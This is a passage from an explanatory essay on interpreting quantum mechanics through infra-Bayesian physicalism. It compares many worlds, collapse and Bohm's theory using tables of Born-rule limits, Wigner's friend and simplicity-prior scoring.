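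| Born probability p | Lower limit for u | Upper limit for u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 98.6% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 85.9% | 99% |
| 50% | 13.4% | 50% |
| 99% | 0.005% | 1% |

Very unlikely events therefore almost always go unseen, and very likely ones are almost always seen, as in ordinary quantum mechanics. For events in between, the theory can differ greatly from the Copenhagen view. If the agent measures a single system with two equally likely outcomes and records its response, u is at the lower limit of 13.4% for each outcome. The chance that either outcome goes unseen is then at most 27%, so there is at least a 73% chance that two copies of the agent exist, one for each outcome. This happens because the physical state includes the values of exotic quantities that depend on both branches at once, even though nobody is likely to measure them.

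In a review in the comments, one of the theory's developers compares it with the older interpretations. As in many worlds, several branches can coexist, but only some of the possible branches exist. The theory gives probabilities for which ones do. If decoherence works as usual, any statistical test a copy runs will agree with the Born rule in the long run.

In the long run, the best policies under this theory are also the same as under the Copenhagen view. Their expected losses are the same too if the agent can always get from any situation to any other. If one measurement permanently decides the agent's fate, the expected losses can differ, but the best policies are still the same. Suppose the measurement has two equally likely outcomes, one with a loss of 1 and the other with no loss. The expected loss is 0.5 under the Copenhagen view but only about 0.13 under this theory, because the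 agent judges the world by its best-off copy.

A thought experiment by Eugene Wigner distinguishes the physicalist theory from collapse more sharply. A friend in a sealed lab measures a particle, and Wigner then measures the whole lab, including the friend. If the wave equation applies to the lab, the friend can act so that Wigner is certain to get one particular result. If the friend's measurement causes a collapse, Wigner's two possible results are equally likely. The physicalist theory makes the same prediction as the wave equation, so a friend who cares about Wigner's result should act differently under this theory than under collapse.

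Wigner and his friend would predict different frequencies for the measurement in this thought experiment, although nobody could carry out that measurement on a person. One commenter objected that the two disagree only about when the collapse happened, not about anything they measure, but that is true only when Wigner just opens the door and asks.

Another commenter asked how probability distributions could represent interference. The reply was that Bohm's theory already does this. Bell's theorem excludes only certain local theories with a single world and ordinary probabilities, so it doesn't apply here. The reply left open whether the physicalist account is local. A more general objection was that information can't be all that exists, since reading a wine's label isn't the same as drinking the wine. This objection concerns physicalism's account of what exists, and the quantum results neither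 weaken nor strengthen it.

The third step assumes the Born rule for every measurable quantity, so the theory explains what the probabilities are probabilities of but doesn't derive them. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also assumes the split between agent and surroundings, which a full physicalist theory is supposed to avoid doing. The review adds that the results still need to be checked for the version of the theory without the monotonicity principle.

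### What each way of scoring favours

The three views share the wave equation and the initial wave function, so only the additional bits can separate them.

| What we score | Many worlds | Collapse | Bohm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complete history | None | Collapse rule and every random outcome | Guiding law and every initial position |
| A law, with probabilities for whatever it leaves open | None | Collapse rule | Guiding law and a distribution of positions |
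| One observer's data | Branch-finding, Born rule and address | Collapse rule, observer-finding and outcomes | Guiding law, observer-finding and positions |

Yudkowsky's verdict holds in the first two rows. In the first row, the advantage of many worlds grows with every random event in the universe, but only if we treat each random history as a separate world. If we instead count a probabilistic law as a world, as Hutter does, the advantage shrinks to the length of a collapse rule or a guiding law. That might be a few hundred bits, which is still a large factor in a program prior.

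In the third row the addresses, outcomes and positions cancel, and the order of the three hypotheses depends on routines that nobody has written. The order matters little for prediction, because the hypotheses make nearly the same predictions and Solomonoff's mixture adds their weights together.

The physicalist test groups the interpretations differently. Bohm's wave function never collapses, so it contains all the branches of Everett's many worlds, including people whose branches have no particles in them. *Demystifying Born's rule* leaves open whether such people are alive. The particles' paths depend only on the wave function's history and the particles' starting positions. If a world's physical state includes that whole history, the paths add no computations, so Bohm's world runs the same ones as Everett's. A world with physical collapse runs fewer, because collapse deletes the other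 branches and the thoughts the people in them would have had.
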